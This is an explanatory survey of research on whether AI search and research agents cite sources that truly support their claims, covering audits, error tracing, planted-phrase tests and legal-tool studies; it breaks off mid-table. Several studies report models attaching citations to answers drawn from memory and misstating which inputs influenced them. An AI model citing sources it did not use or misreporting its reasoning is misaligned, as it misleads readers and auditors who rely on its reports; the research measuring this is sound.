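Liu and colleagues ran the best-known early audit of citation support in commercial products. In early 2023, they put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that wrote answers with citations: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. Human annotators found that citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers, and that 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence.

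Answers that annotators found more useful tended to have less accurate citations, with a correlation of −0.96. That figure presumably rests on only four data points, one average for each engine. The researchers suggest that some engines copied or closely paraphrased web pages, which kept the citations accurate but made the answers less relevant to the question.

These products are now far out of date. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 newer models as deep research agents. Software paired each sentence in a report with its citations and downloaded the cited pages. A language model then judged whether each page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

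For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of the links worked. The pages cited by the 11 frontier models were relevant 81% to 96% of the time, but they supported the facts only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the time. A reader who opens a link and finds a page about the right subject therefore can't assume that it supports the claim.

The researchers also varied how many tool calls, mostly searches, two of the models could make:

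| Maximum tool calls | Support, GPT-5.4 | Support, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues conclude that models lose track of which source contains which fact as they gather more material.

The paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each percentage, and the samples may be very small. Claude's scores at ten calls (92.3% for relevance and 74.4% for support) fit a sample of 39 citations, and its 80% at two calls could be four out of five. If the samples were that small, Claude's decline could be due to chance. GPT-5.4's decline is too large to be due to chance, though a few bad reports could account for much of it.

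The judge may also not have seen the whole page. For the relevance check, the researchers cut each source to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. They don't mention a cut for the support check, but their published procedure passes the same downloaded text to both checks. If the cut applied to both, a claim supported only later in the page would fail, because the judge had to count missing facts as unsupported. Relevance scores would hardly drop, since the start of a page usually makes its topic clear. This would be consistent with the study's finding of high relevance and low support.

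Cutting pages short like this would lower the scores at every search limit, so it would explain the decline only if models that searched more also cited longer pages, or details further down the page. That's plausible, but the researchers didn't repeat the check with longer excerpts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which may also have lowered the scores. A model that wrote three sentences of background and cited a source only for the fourth would get three extra failures if the source didn't cover the background.

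### Where the errors enter

A developer can't tell from a low support score what went wrong. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open-source research systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. Each system divides the work among several agents. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes on the results, and an orchestrator puts together the final report.

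The method compares each agent's output only with what that agent received, and sorts the errors into four types:

- **Hallucination:** the agent's input doesn't support the sentence.
- **Uncited input:** the input supports the sentence, but only with material that had no citation.
- **Uncited output:** the input had a citation, and the agent left it out.
- **Insufficient citations:** the agent kept some of the citations that the sentence needs but not all of them.

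The researchers traced each unsupported sentence in a final report backward from the orchestrator until they found an agent that had made an error.

Citation recall was 59% for AI-Q, 29% for MS-Agent and 7% for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 85% of the errors in final reports came from the orchestrator. About 31% of AI-Q's errors were hallucinations. In most of the rest, the agent's input contained the information, but the citation was missing or incomplete. So when a support check fails, the model may have made the claim up, or it may have read a page that supports the claim and then cited the wrong one. In TrajectoryKit, which ran a much smaller model at every stage, 95% of the errors were hallucinations.

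A large share of the errors was traced to AI-Q's orchestrator, even though it made mistakes in only 31% of its sampled sentences, compared with 71% for the researcher agent. One reason is that many of the researcher's notes never reach the final report. The tracing method also starts at the end and stops at the first error it finds, so if both agents mishandled the same fact, it attributes the error to the orchestrator.

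Agents that handled one document at a time did much better. Only 4% of the excerpts that AI-Q's searcher took from single pages had errors, but the error rate was 62% when it summarized all the results of a search together. This fits Onweller and colleagues' finding that support falls as models search more.

Hirsch and colleagues tried two fixes on AI-Q, using 50 research questions. One gave the orchestrator the original excerpts instead of the researcher's notes, and the other instructed it not to use information without citations. Each raised recall from about 65% to 70%. Precision rose from 88% to 94% with the excerpts and to 91% with the instruction. The recall figures have standard errors of three to four points, so the gain in recall is uncertain, but both fixes are easy to try.

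### Right answers in the wrong place

When someone asks which page or passage contains a claim, the location is part of the answer. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can give it, using 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents that averaged 41 pages. Each model had to answer the question and give the page and coordinates of a box around every paragraph, table or figure it used.

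A box matches the correct one if both are on the same page and their overlap is at least half of the total area they cover. The main score, strict attributed accuracy, gives credit only when the answer is right and the evidence passes. Evidence passes if a language model judges that it supports the answer, or if the boxes match at least 60% of the essential passages.

| Model | Answer quality (out of 100) | Essential pages found | Essential passages matched | Strict attributed accuracy |
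|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86 | 88% | 66% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87 | 83% | 31% | 59% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (best open model) | 72 | 58% | 11% | 23% |

One question was about the hourly rates if a client extended a contract for the maximum time allowed. GPT-5.4 correctly gave $170 for a technical lead in the first extra year, but put its box around a different price table, which listed $145. A reader who checked the citation would mistakenly conclude that the answer was wrong.

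Ma and colleagues argue that models really do cite the wrong evidence, and don't just draw boxes badly. Slightly misplaced boxes made up only 1% to 5% of failures, while wrong pages and wrong passages made up 35% to 52%. (Most of the rest were wrong answers.)

A follow-up suggests that, for open models, much of the problem is having to give coordinates. In *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) gave six open models 719 of the questions and had them quote their evidence instead of giving coordinates. Software then looked up each quote in the document. The share of essential passages found rose from at most 8% to between 26% and 47%. Among correct answers, the share without adequate evidence fell from 82–97% to 39–65%.

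The way CiteVQA classifies failures helps reconcile the two papers. If a model bases its answer on the right paragraph but gives coordinates for another part of the page, the benchmark counts this as citing the wrong passage and can't distinguish it from relying on the wrong paragraph. Even with quotes, though, at least 39% of each model's correct answers lacked adequate evidence.

Image quality explains some of the gap between open and commercial models. The open models received smaller page images than GPT-5.4, and Gemini received the PDF files themselves. Halving the number of pixels cut Qwen3-VL-235B's strict score from 23% to 12%, while its answer quality fell only from 72 to 67.

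Chatbot users will find it more practical to ask for a page number and a short quote than for coordinates. They can search the document for the quote, and if it isn't there, that is a clear warning. The software in the follow-up couldn't give this warning because it matched every quote to some part of the document, including any the model had invented.

### How reliable are automated judges?

Most of these results depend on a language model to judge whether a source supports a claim. Gao and colleagues' judge agreed with human annotators about 85% of the time for recall and 78% for precision. In *CiteVQA*, the judge's average scores were close to those of experts on 200 samples. The judge may still have disagreed with the experts about individual answers, because a judge that is too strict on some answers and too lenient on others can have the right average.

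Newer judges often do better, but human annotators also disagree. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three models with two human annotators and found agreement between 80% and 95%. The annotators agreed with each other on 88% of the 49 claims they both labeled. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator accepted, which the researchers attribute to the model treating overstatement more strictly. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) reports closer agreement for a small model, GPT-4o mini. Its Cohen's kappa against the majority judgment of three annotators was 0.79 to 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

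Leung, Lumer and colleagues followed *Cited but Not Verified* with *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), which tested judges on a much harder set. They built a report with 624 pairs of claims and citations and planted errors in about 60% of the claims. For example, one claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum, while the cited textbook defines it as an infinite one. Only 18% of the citations supported the claims they were paired with, so many of the unaltered claims must have lacked support too.

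Eight judges scored between 0.65 and 0.75 on F1, which combines the share of accepted citations that were good with the share of good citations that the judge accepted. The differences between judges were within the margin of error, so the more expensive ones were not clearly better.

To see what an F1 of 0.75 could mean in practice, suppose the judge makes equal numbers of both kinds of mistake. It would then accept 75% of the good citations in this set and about 6% of the bad ones. If it made mistakes at the same rates on a report with half of its citations good, it would put support at:

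0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 6% ≈ 40%

The real figure would be 50%. A judge like this would make a research agent look worse than it is, and a more lenient judge with the same F1 could make it look better. Leung and colleagues found that judges with similar F1 scores differed in this way.

The reference labels in this test are also not fully independent of the judges. Six language models proposed the labels before a person reviewed them, and two of the eight judges were among those six. These two came first on relevance and on support, but another model came first on support in the cases where the six had disagreed and a person had to decide.

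Choosing answers by a judge's score makes the score less trustworthy. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest recall, as scored by an automatic judge. On one set of questions, this raised recall by 8.6 points in the judge's scores but by only 4.6 points in people's ratings. The same problem can arise when developers use support scores as rewards in training.

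*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) treats any single judge's verdict as uncertain and estimates how much error remains by comparing verdicts with reference labels. Readers can do something similar on a small scale by checking a few citations themselves, preferably including some the judge accepted.

### Accurate citations of false sources

A perfect judge of support would still miss errors in the source. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth out of their definition and recommend measuring the quality of sources separately.

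If a journal retracts the magnesium trial because its authors invented the data, a model that cites it accurately still gets perfect scores for recall and precision. To catch the problem, the judge would need the retraction notice, which might be on a different page from the copy the model read. A second citation may not help either if it leads to a review that included the invented data.

The programmer can run into this too. The comment above `send_with_backoff` might still describe three attempts after a colleague has raised the limit to five. An agent that cites the comment for "gives up after three attempts" would then be citing it accurately but misinforming the programmer. The programmer can check the claim by reading or running the code below the comment, whereas the person with migraines can't rerun the trial.

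Careful wording can limit the harm from a retracted source. Once the trial is retracted, "Magnesium makes attacks rarer" is unfounded, but "One trial of 80 adults reported fewer attacks" is still true. The second wording also gives the reader a reason to look for other trials before relying on the result.

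## Did the model use the source it cites?

Suppose someone gives two models the same article and asks each for the capital of Germany. Both correctly answer "Berlin" and cite the article, which contains that fact. One model took the answer from the article, while the other had learned it in training and cited the article because it matched. A reader can't tell which model used the article, because both answers have the same support.

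Changing the article could show which model relied on it. If the article said "Munich" instead of "Berlin", the model that relied on it would answer "Munich", while the other would still answer "Berlin" and might cite the article even though it now contradicts that answer. The original article supports both models' answers equally, but citation faithfulness depends on how each model would respond to such a change.

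That response is harder to interpret when a model has more than one way to reach an answer. A model might take "Berlin" from the article but fall back on memory if the article changes. Wallat and colleagues expect a faithful model either to change its statement when a cited document changes or to reach the same statement by another route. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the document. They also propose a condition that is easier to test. Adding irrelevant material shouldn't change the citations if the answer stays the same.

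### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues tested this condition on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer, Cohere, trained to answer from supplied documents. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words from a cited part of the answer and add them to a different passage.
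3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in its prompt.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for those words.

The planted words were typically a short phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", with no information about which penguin is the largest. If the model cites a passage because of such a phrase, it is probably matching words. Wallat and colleagues treat this as a sign of post-rationalization, which means attaching a passage to a finished answer.

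When the altered passage came from a random document, Command R+ cited that passage 12% of the time. The rate was 57% for passages that the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. These rates cover only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the copied words appeared in the new answer.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, even though passage 1 was still in the prompt.

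Khan and Bhuyan conclude that the model cited a source it hadn't used. That is likely for the second citation, but the first may have been faithful, because the model could have taken the answer from the Ledger article both times. The test shows that four words can make the model stop citing a good source, but not how often it answers from memory.

Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the model may have cited passage 4 because it was following their prompt imperfectly. The prompt told it to use only the numbered passages, and after the change, passage 4 did contain part of the answer. They didn't check by hand how often this explanation might apply.

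### Why the test needs a control

A model might cite the altered passage even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore measured how often it did so and subtracted that rate:

attributable rate = citation rate with the planted words − citation rate without them

The table gives the range across four sets of questions.

| Passage that received the words | With planted words | Without them | Attributable rate |
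|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited | 3% to 15% | 0% | 3 to 15 points |
| Taken from another question | 2% to 11% | 0% to 1% | 2 to 11 points |
| Already cited for another sentence | 79% to 90% | 100% | −21 to −10 points |

The last row shows why the control matters. It counts a citation anywhere in the answer, and the researchers chose these passages because the original answer cited them. Without the control, 79% to 90% would look like evidence of widespread post-rationalization. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the sentence they had copied from, the attributable rate was 11 to 20 points, though only one dataset had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

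The control rate in the first row is zero by design, because removing the planted words restores the original prompt. The model was set to always give the same answer to the same prompt, and its original answer didn't cite the passage for the sentence in question.

Khan and Bhuyan use this version as their main measure. The attributable rates were 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. RAGTruth uses general web pages and has longer answers, while the others use Wikipedia, but the results don't show which difference explains the lower rate.

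These rates are far below the 57% for Command R+, possibly because Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original as the citation. Command R+ could cite several documents for the same phrase, so it could add the altered one and keep the original.

### Training on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards. The rewards depended mainly on whether the final answer matched a reference answer. The table gives the attributable rates for planting words in a passage that the model was given but had not cited.

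| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents clearly improved. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did worse than the original model. This isn't surprising, since agents lost no reward for citing the wrong passage if their answer was right. Rewarding correct citations might have a different effect.

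The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more. The original model's highest post-rationalization rate was 14.8%, so training could have reduced it by a third without the study detecting the change.

The test also gave the agents five fixed passages and did not let them search, although their developers had trained them to run several searches. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The results may not apply to agents that choose their own sources, or to models much larger than 7 billion parameters.

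### Removing a passage or changing it

Planting tests whether a citation moves. To find out what the answer depends on, researchers can remove parts of the source text. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a method that does this without using the model's own citations:

1. Split the supplied text into sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of them and calculate the probability that the model would give its original answer from the rest.
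3. Repeat this with different selections, for example 32 times.
4. Fit a simple formula that predicts the probability from which sentences remain.

If p is the probability of the original answer, the formula is:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each v is 1 if the sentence remains and 0 if it is removed, and each w is that sentence's score. The constant b is the prediction with every sentence removed. If removing one sentence lowers the probability from 90% to 50%, the left side falls from about 2.2 to 0, so the sentence's score is about 2.2. The fitting method sets most scores to zero because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 removals were enough to score 98 sentences.

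ContextCite can trace a mistake to its source when a support check can't. If a model misreads the magnesium trial, there may be no passage that supports its claim, but ContextCite can still identify the sentence the model misread. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, and its scores predicted the effect of removing sentences better than simpler methods did.

Removal works less well when the model has another source for the same fact. If two abstracts report the same result, removing one may change nothing. ContextCite partly avoids this by removing random combinations, so both abstracts are missing about a quarter of the time. But it can't remove what the model learned in training. A low score could mean that the model ignored the sentence, or that it used the sentence but could also have answered from memory.

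Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, changed facts instead of removing them. They looked for a number, often a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. They counted the answer as coming from the passages if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it repeated the original.

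In one case, the altered passages gave 1866 as the founding date of the Seljuk Empire, but the model still answered 1037 and cited two of them. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, the model answered "June 29, 1967". This answer is wrong, but the citation is faithful because the year came from the passages.

Across six open models, the share of answers that came from memory, among those the test could classify, ranged from 1.2% for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory had citations, about the same as for answers from the passages. A reader could therefore tell almost nothing about where an answer came from by checking whether it had a citation.

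The first version of the test gave rates roughly twice as high because the researchers had changed the passages but not their titles. A model could still read the correct year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics", and the test would wrongly count its answer as coming from memory.

Qwen models also gave the original date more often when the false date was further from it. When the false date was two to five years off, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters gave the original date in 4.6% and 8.5% of cases, compared with 16.3% and 17.6% when it was 120 to 200 years off. So the test partly measures a reasonable refusal to believe an implausible date.

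Abbas and colleagues also tried ContextCite on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where it did no better than chance at telling whether an answer came from memory or followed the passages. But only 35 answers counted as coming from memory, and the labels came from changing facts, whereas ContextCite measures the effect of removing them. The result shows that the two tests can disagree, but not that ContextCite is bad at measuring the effect of removing a sentence.

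### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss looked inside Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to see what makes it add a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a document containing the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with a similar sentence about something else. They then copied some of the network's internal values from one run into the other and checked whether this changed the model's preference for an opening bracket over a full stop.

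They scored each change as follows, where each term is the bracket's score minus the full stop's:

effect = (after copying − irrelevant document) / (relevant document − irrelevant document)

An effect of 1 means that copying the values fully restored the preference for citing, and 0 means that it did nothing.

Many parts of the network contributed to citing. Disrupting certain single components removed more than 60% of the effect, but restoring a single component typically brought back only 10% to 30%. An important early signal was whether the subject of the question also appeared in the document. Copying the internal values at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or disrupt citing, even though the question was identical in both runs.

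If the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it, the internal values at the answer, "Kampala", should have been among the most important for producing the citation. Van Dort and Heuss say they weren't, although they also report a cluster of effects there in the later layers. When they increased the output of the components that promote citing by 20%, the model supplied over 90% of the citations it had left out, and the accuracy of its answers barely changed. This suggests answering and citing are at least partly separate processes.

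Name matching could explain why planting "Heath Ledger plays the" moved a citation. But this experiment can't show whether the match alone is enough, because the irrelevant documents were about other subjects. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would be a better test. The researchers also didn't trace how the model produces its answer, and their detailed analysis covers one model with one document at a time.

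### When support isn't enough

Many readers could reasonably not care whether the model used the source it cites. A doctor who remembers a dose and then finds a reference for it hasn't misled anyone, and a colleague can still check the reference. Similarly, if a passage establishes a model's claim, the reader has a good reason to believe the claim however the model produced it.

Whether the model used the source matters when documents change. Suppose a clinic gives its assistant the current dosing guideline, then replaces it with a new version that lowers the maximum dose of a drug. A model that had been answering from memory might keep giving the old dose while citing the new guideline. Before the change, the guideline would have supported the model's answers, so checking the citations would not have warned the clinic.

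Abbas and colleagues used four small automated checkers to test whether cited passages supported a model's answers. The checkers were little or no better than chance at identifying answers that came from memory. Abbas and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable because the model picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That explains the problem before a document changes, but in their test the altered passages contradicted the answers, so a better checker should have detected the mismatch.

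The most useful response is to report the conflict. When the passages gave 2029 as the year of *Jersey Shore*'s last season, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model repeated the date but warned that it might be an error. It reported conflicts in about a quarter of all cases, while the smaller Qwen models almost never did.

A model that answers from memory and then finds matching passages can get high support scores on well-known facts. Those scores don't show that it can read an unfamiliar document correctly, which it needs to do for questions it can't answer from memory.

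The results from Abbas and colleagues are somewhat reassuring. When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce the original number without the passages, it still usually followed the altered passages, and 13.2% of its answers counted as coming from memory. That share fell to 2.9% when it couldn't produce the number. Still, anyone testing whether a system uses its documents should choose facts it couldn't have learned in training, such as details from private files.

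### Auditing how a decision was reached

An auditor may need to know why a system reached a decision, not just whether a rule could justify it. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested this in *Cited but Not Consulted* by asking seven open models to decide legal questions and name the authority they relied on. The researchers kept the facts the same and changed the authority. For example, they asked whether the facts violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, and then whether they violated Article 3, which prohibits torture.

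The models named the correct authority in 67% to 100% of answers. When the authority changed, their verdicts changed in 30% to 77% of cases on questions from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court, and in 43% to 50% on questions about contracts. But changing the authority also changes the question, and the correct verdict may stay the same, for instance if the facts violate neither article.

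The contract questions included twelve cases per model in which the correct verdict did change. The models changed their verdicts in 50% to 67% of these. They were right on 58% to 77% of the contract questions overall. A model that considered both terms but was right only 70% of the time would change its verdict in about 58% of cases if its errors were independent, because it would get both right in 49% and both wrong in 9%. Ordinary mistakes could therefore explain much of the shortfall, and the models did not necessarily ignore the contract terms when they failed to change their verdicts.

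In another test, Sadhu and colleagues replaced only the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe". This changed the answer in at most 22% of cases. But the rest of the text may have contained enough to answer without the name, so a careful lawyer might not have changed the answer either. The study is a good reason not to treat a named authority as proof of how a model decided, but it doesn't show how often the models ignored the law.

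An auditor who asks a model what influenced its answer may get a wrong reply. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven frontier models questions and included a user's suggested answer with each. The models had to end their responses by naming any supplied information that their answer depended on. The researchers then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model had followed it but gave that answer at most once in the four repeats.

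Claude Opus 5.5 credited 10% of influential suggestions, and GPT-6.1-sol credited 17%. GPT-5.5 credited 55%, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that made no difference. To combine both kinds of error, Zhou and colleagues scored each model by averaging the share of influential suggestions it credited and the share of other suggestions it did not credit. The eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, where 0.50 is chance.

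These results may not carry over to documents. When Zhou and colleagues gave an open model, Qwen3-8B, passages that argued for a wrong answer, it tended to credit them even when they hadn't affected its answer. It made the opposite mistake with user suggestions, which it almost never credited. Training the model on examples labeled by whether the information had changed its answer raised its score from 0.49 to 0.86 for suggestions and from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 for passages.

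An auditor with access to the system can rerun a case with the cited document removed or changed. If the decision is consistently different over several runs, that is good evidence that the document mattered. If the decision stays the same, the document may still have reinforced it.

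## Retrieval and exact quotation

Most readers can't change a system's documents and run it again, as an auditor can. Designers can act earlier by choosing when to show the model the sources and when to add citations. Buchmann and Gurevych distinguish three orders: citing while writing, selecting evidence before writing, and adding citations afterward.

### Three orders of work

Suppose the person with migraines asks whether magnesium makes attacks rarer, and a search finds five abstracts.

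A model that cites while writing receives all five abstracts and produces "Adults taking magnesium had fewer attacks [3]" in one pass. Software can reject a citation to abstract 6, so when the sources are in the prompt, this method guarantees only that the cited source exists. The model may still choose the wrong number, or it may answer from its training and cite abstract 3 because it matches.

A model can select and copy out the useful passages first, then write its answer from those alone. Software can check the copies, which confirms that the source exists here too. This order also comes closest to guaranteeing that the model uses the source, because it selects the evidence before it has a statement to justify. But the model can still add something from parametric memory or misread a passage, so the source may not support the answer.

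When citations are added afterward, the model first writes the whole answer, and a second step then looks for an abstract to match each sentence. The source exists because the citation comes from a database record. If the model wrote the answer from memory, it can't have used the source, so the citation is a post-rationalization by design. Here too, the source may not support the sentence, though a system can check each finished sentence against its source and delete or rewrite those that fail.

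None of the three guarantees truth, since all of them could cite a retracted trial.

The system in *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) selects evidence before generating text and cites short passages, which cut fact-checking time by almost half with little effect on citation accuracy.

Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, combine the orders in three steps:

1. The model writes a draft with citations, and a small checking model removes statements that the cited passages don't support.
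2. The model reads the passages one at a time and writes a short answer from each useful one. The checking model removes unsupported statements again, and software labels the rest with the passage's number.
3. The model merges everything that survived into a final answer and reuses the labels.

In the second step, the model can't cite the wrong passage because it has only one. That should help, since the research agents Hirsch and colleagues studied made far fewer errors with single pages than with many at once. Across five open models, Qian and colleagues report better citations and about the same answer accuracy. But the method has no check after the last step, so a sentence could change during the merge and keep its old label. It also requires many more calls to the model than writing the answer once.

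### Citing more or citing correctly

In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared citing while writing with adding citations afterward. Nearly all of their systems used the same small Llama model. They measured coverage, the share of expected citations that appear in the answer, and correctness, the harmonic mean of citation precision and recall.

| Task | Coverage, while writing | Coverage, afterward | Correctness, while writing | Correctness, afterward |
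|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (ALCE) | 37% | 75% | 21% | 42% |
| Questions about long documents (LongBench-Cite) | 65% | 78% | 12% | 12% |
| Sentences from scientific papers (REASONS) | 97% | 99% | 27% | 26% |
| Claims to verify (FEVER) | 27% | 74% | 94% | 75% |

Saxena and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off in which adding citations afterward covers more and citing while writing is more precise, but the results clearly show this only on FEVER. On ALCE, adding citations afterward was better on both measures, and on the other two tasks correctness was about equal.

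The FEVER figures are also hard to interpret. Coverage and recall have nearly the same definition in the paper. If recall were 27%, then even with perfect precision, correctness could be at most:

2 × 1 × 0.27 / (1 + 0.27) ≈ 43%

The reported figure is 94%, so the two measures must differ in some way that the definitions don't show. Correctness may cover only the claims that received a citation, in which case the system cited rarely but was usually right when it did.

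Retrieval mattered more than whether a system cited while writing or afterward. Adding retrieval to the systems that cite while writing raised their correctness on FEVER from 27% to 77%. Retrieval may also explain why Gao and colleagues got the opposite result on ALCE, where adding citations afterward gave much lower recall. In their experiment, ChatGPT had answered from memory, so some of its sentences may have had no suitable passage to cite.

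Two librarians also rated samples of the answers. They judged every claim to be supported in 78% of the answers with citations added afterward and 69% of the others. They marked "hallucinated" citations in 37% and 41%, respectively, but this label included any source outside the reference collection, so those aren't rates of invented sources.

### Correct answers with missing citations

Buchmann and Gurevych studied correct answers that cite only part of the evidence, as in the Kinshasa example. They gave 18 models questions with about 20 documents each and knew which documents contained the evidence. They scored citations only when the answer was right.

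When one document was enough to answer a question, every model with at least 3 billion parameters cited it more than 95% of the time. Questions that needed several documents were harder. On MuSiQue, whose questions require two to four linked facts, GPT-5.2 cited 87% of the necessary documents in its correct answers and Llama 3.1 8B cited 54%.

The missing document was usually from an early step. Suppose the person with migraines asks whether the team behind the largest magnesium trial also tested riboflavin. One abstract identifies the team, and another reports its riboflavin trial. A model that behaves as in this study would tend to cite only the second, because it contains the answer. The reader then can't tell from the citation that the researchers who tested riboflavin also ran the largest magnesium trial.

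Most models gave too few citations on these questions. Asking for more might not fix that, because models that gave closer to the right number also tended to cite more wrong documents. The first citation in an answer was usually the most reliable, except in answers from the GPT models.

On MuSiQue, models cited better when they had already learned the facts in training. Buchmann and Gurevych had expected them to cite worse, since they would need the documents less.

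The researchers reduced the problem by combining the model's own citation choices with scores from ordinary search methods and with attention values, which measure how strongly the network weighs each part of its input as it generates text. Averaged over all the datasets, this improved citation scores by at least 5% in relative terms for each of six models.

### Correcting an answer after writing it

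A system that looks for sources after answering can also use them to correct the answer. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, using 160 questions about four European heart guidelines. GPT-5.4 answered from memory in six or seven sentences. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1 mini, split the answer into claims, retrieved five guideline passages for each, and judged whether they supported or contradicted it. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the contradicted claims, up to three times. They ran all the questions three times under each of four search settings, which produced 1,920 final answers.

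The researchers checked by hand all 606 claims that the cheaper model rejected on its first pass. Of these, 284 (47%) contradicted the guidelines. The model was wrong about 235, and the rest agreed with another source or a different version of the guideline.

Grouping repeated errors left 59 distinct ones. Two thirds of these gave a slightly wrong number or distorted a recommendation, for example by making it too strong or too weak, as in writing "is recommended" where the guideline uses "should be considered". Such errors are easy to miss because the cited passage does discuss the treatment in question.

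Rewriting fixed 38 of the 59 errors completely, but it also introduced new ones. When the checker rejected a correct claim, GPT-5.4 sometimes replaced it with a false one. Of the 49 real errors that the checker still flagged in final answers, 17 came from the corrections.

Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but this figure includes only errors that the checker flagged. A doctor who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts found five mistakes. From this, the researchers estimate that about 450 of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong (range 95 to 963), or roughly one wrong claim for every four answers. The true share of answers with an error is therefore probably well above 1.7%.

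Repeating the check helped. One run caught 36% to 41% of the known errors, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%.

Deleting a doubtful claim may be safer than rewriting it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that fewer hallucinations remained after deletion than after rewriting, according to all three automated judges. The judges' estimates of how much rewriting improved on the original answers differed, with one at 28 percentage points and another at 1.5.

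### With and without retrieval

Sellers of legal research tools made strong claims for retrieval early on. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three such tools in spring 2024, along with GPT-4 without retrieval. They registered just over 200 legal questions in advance and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it.

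Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the legal questions they were asked, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. GPT-4 hallucinated more often than all three. Earlier work found that general models hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal questions.

Some of this advantage came from giving fewer complete answers. Ask Practical Law AI gave an incomplete answer or none to 62% of the questions, and nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated. When only direct answers were compared, neither it nor Westlaw's tool was significantly more reliable than GPT-4, even though the researchers had told GPT-4 to avoid hedging.

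The tools mostly cited real cases but misdescribed them. Westlaw's tool attributed a rule about repaying fraudulent loans to the Supreme Court, which had ruled the opposite. It also sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations in a second pass and left out cases marked as overruled. That would keep overruled cases out of the citations but leave their claims in the text, with no source for a lawyer to check.

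These products and GPT-4 are now old. The best recent comparison is *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), which tested the same models with and without web search. Each conversation had three questions, all asking for citations. An automated judge looked up the sources, read the full text where it could, and counted a claim as hallucinated if the source was wrong or didn't support it. For code, the table instead gives the share of answers with an invented package, import or function call.

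| Subject | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
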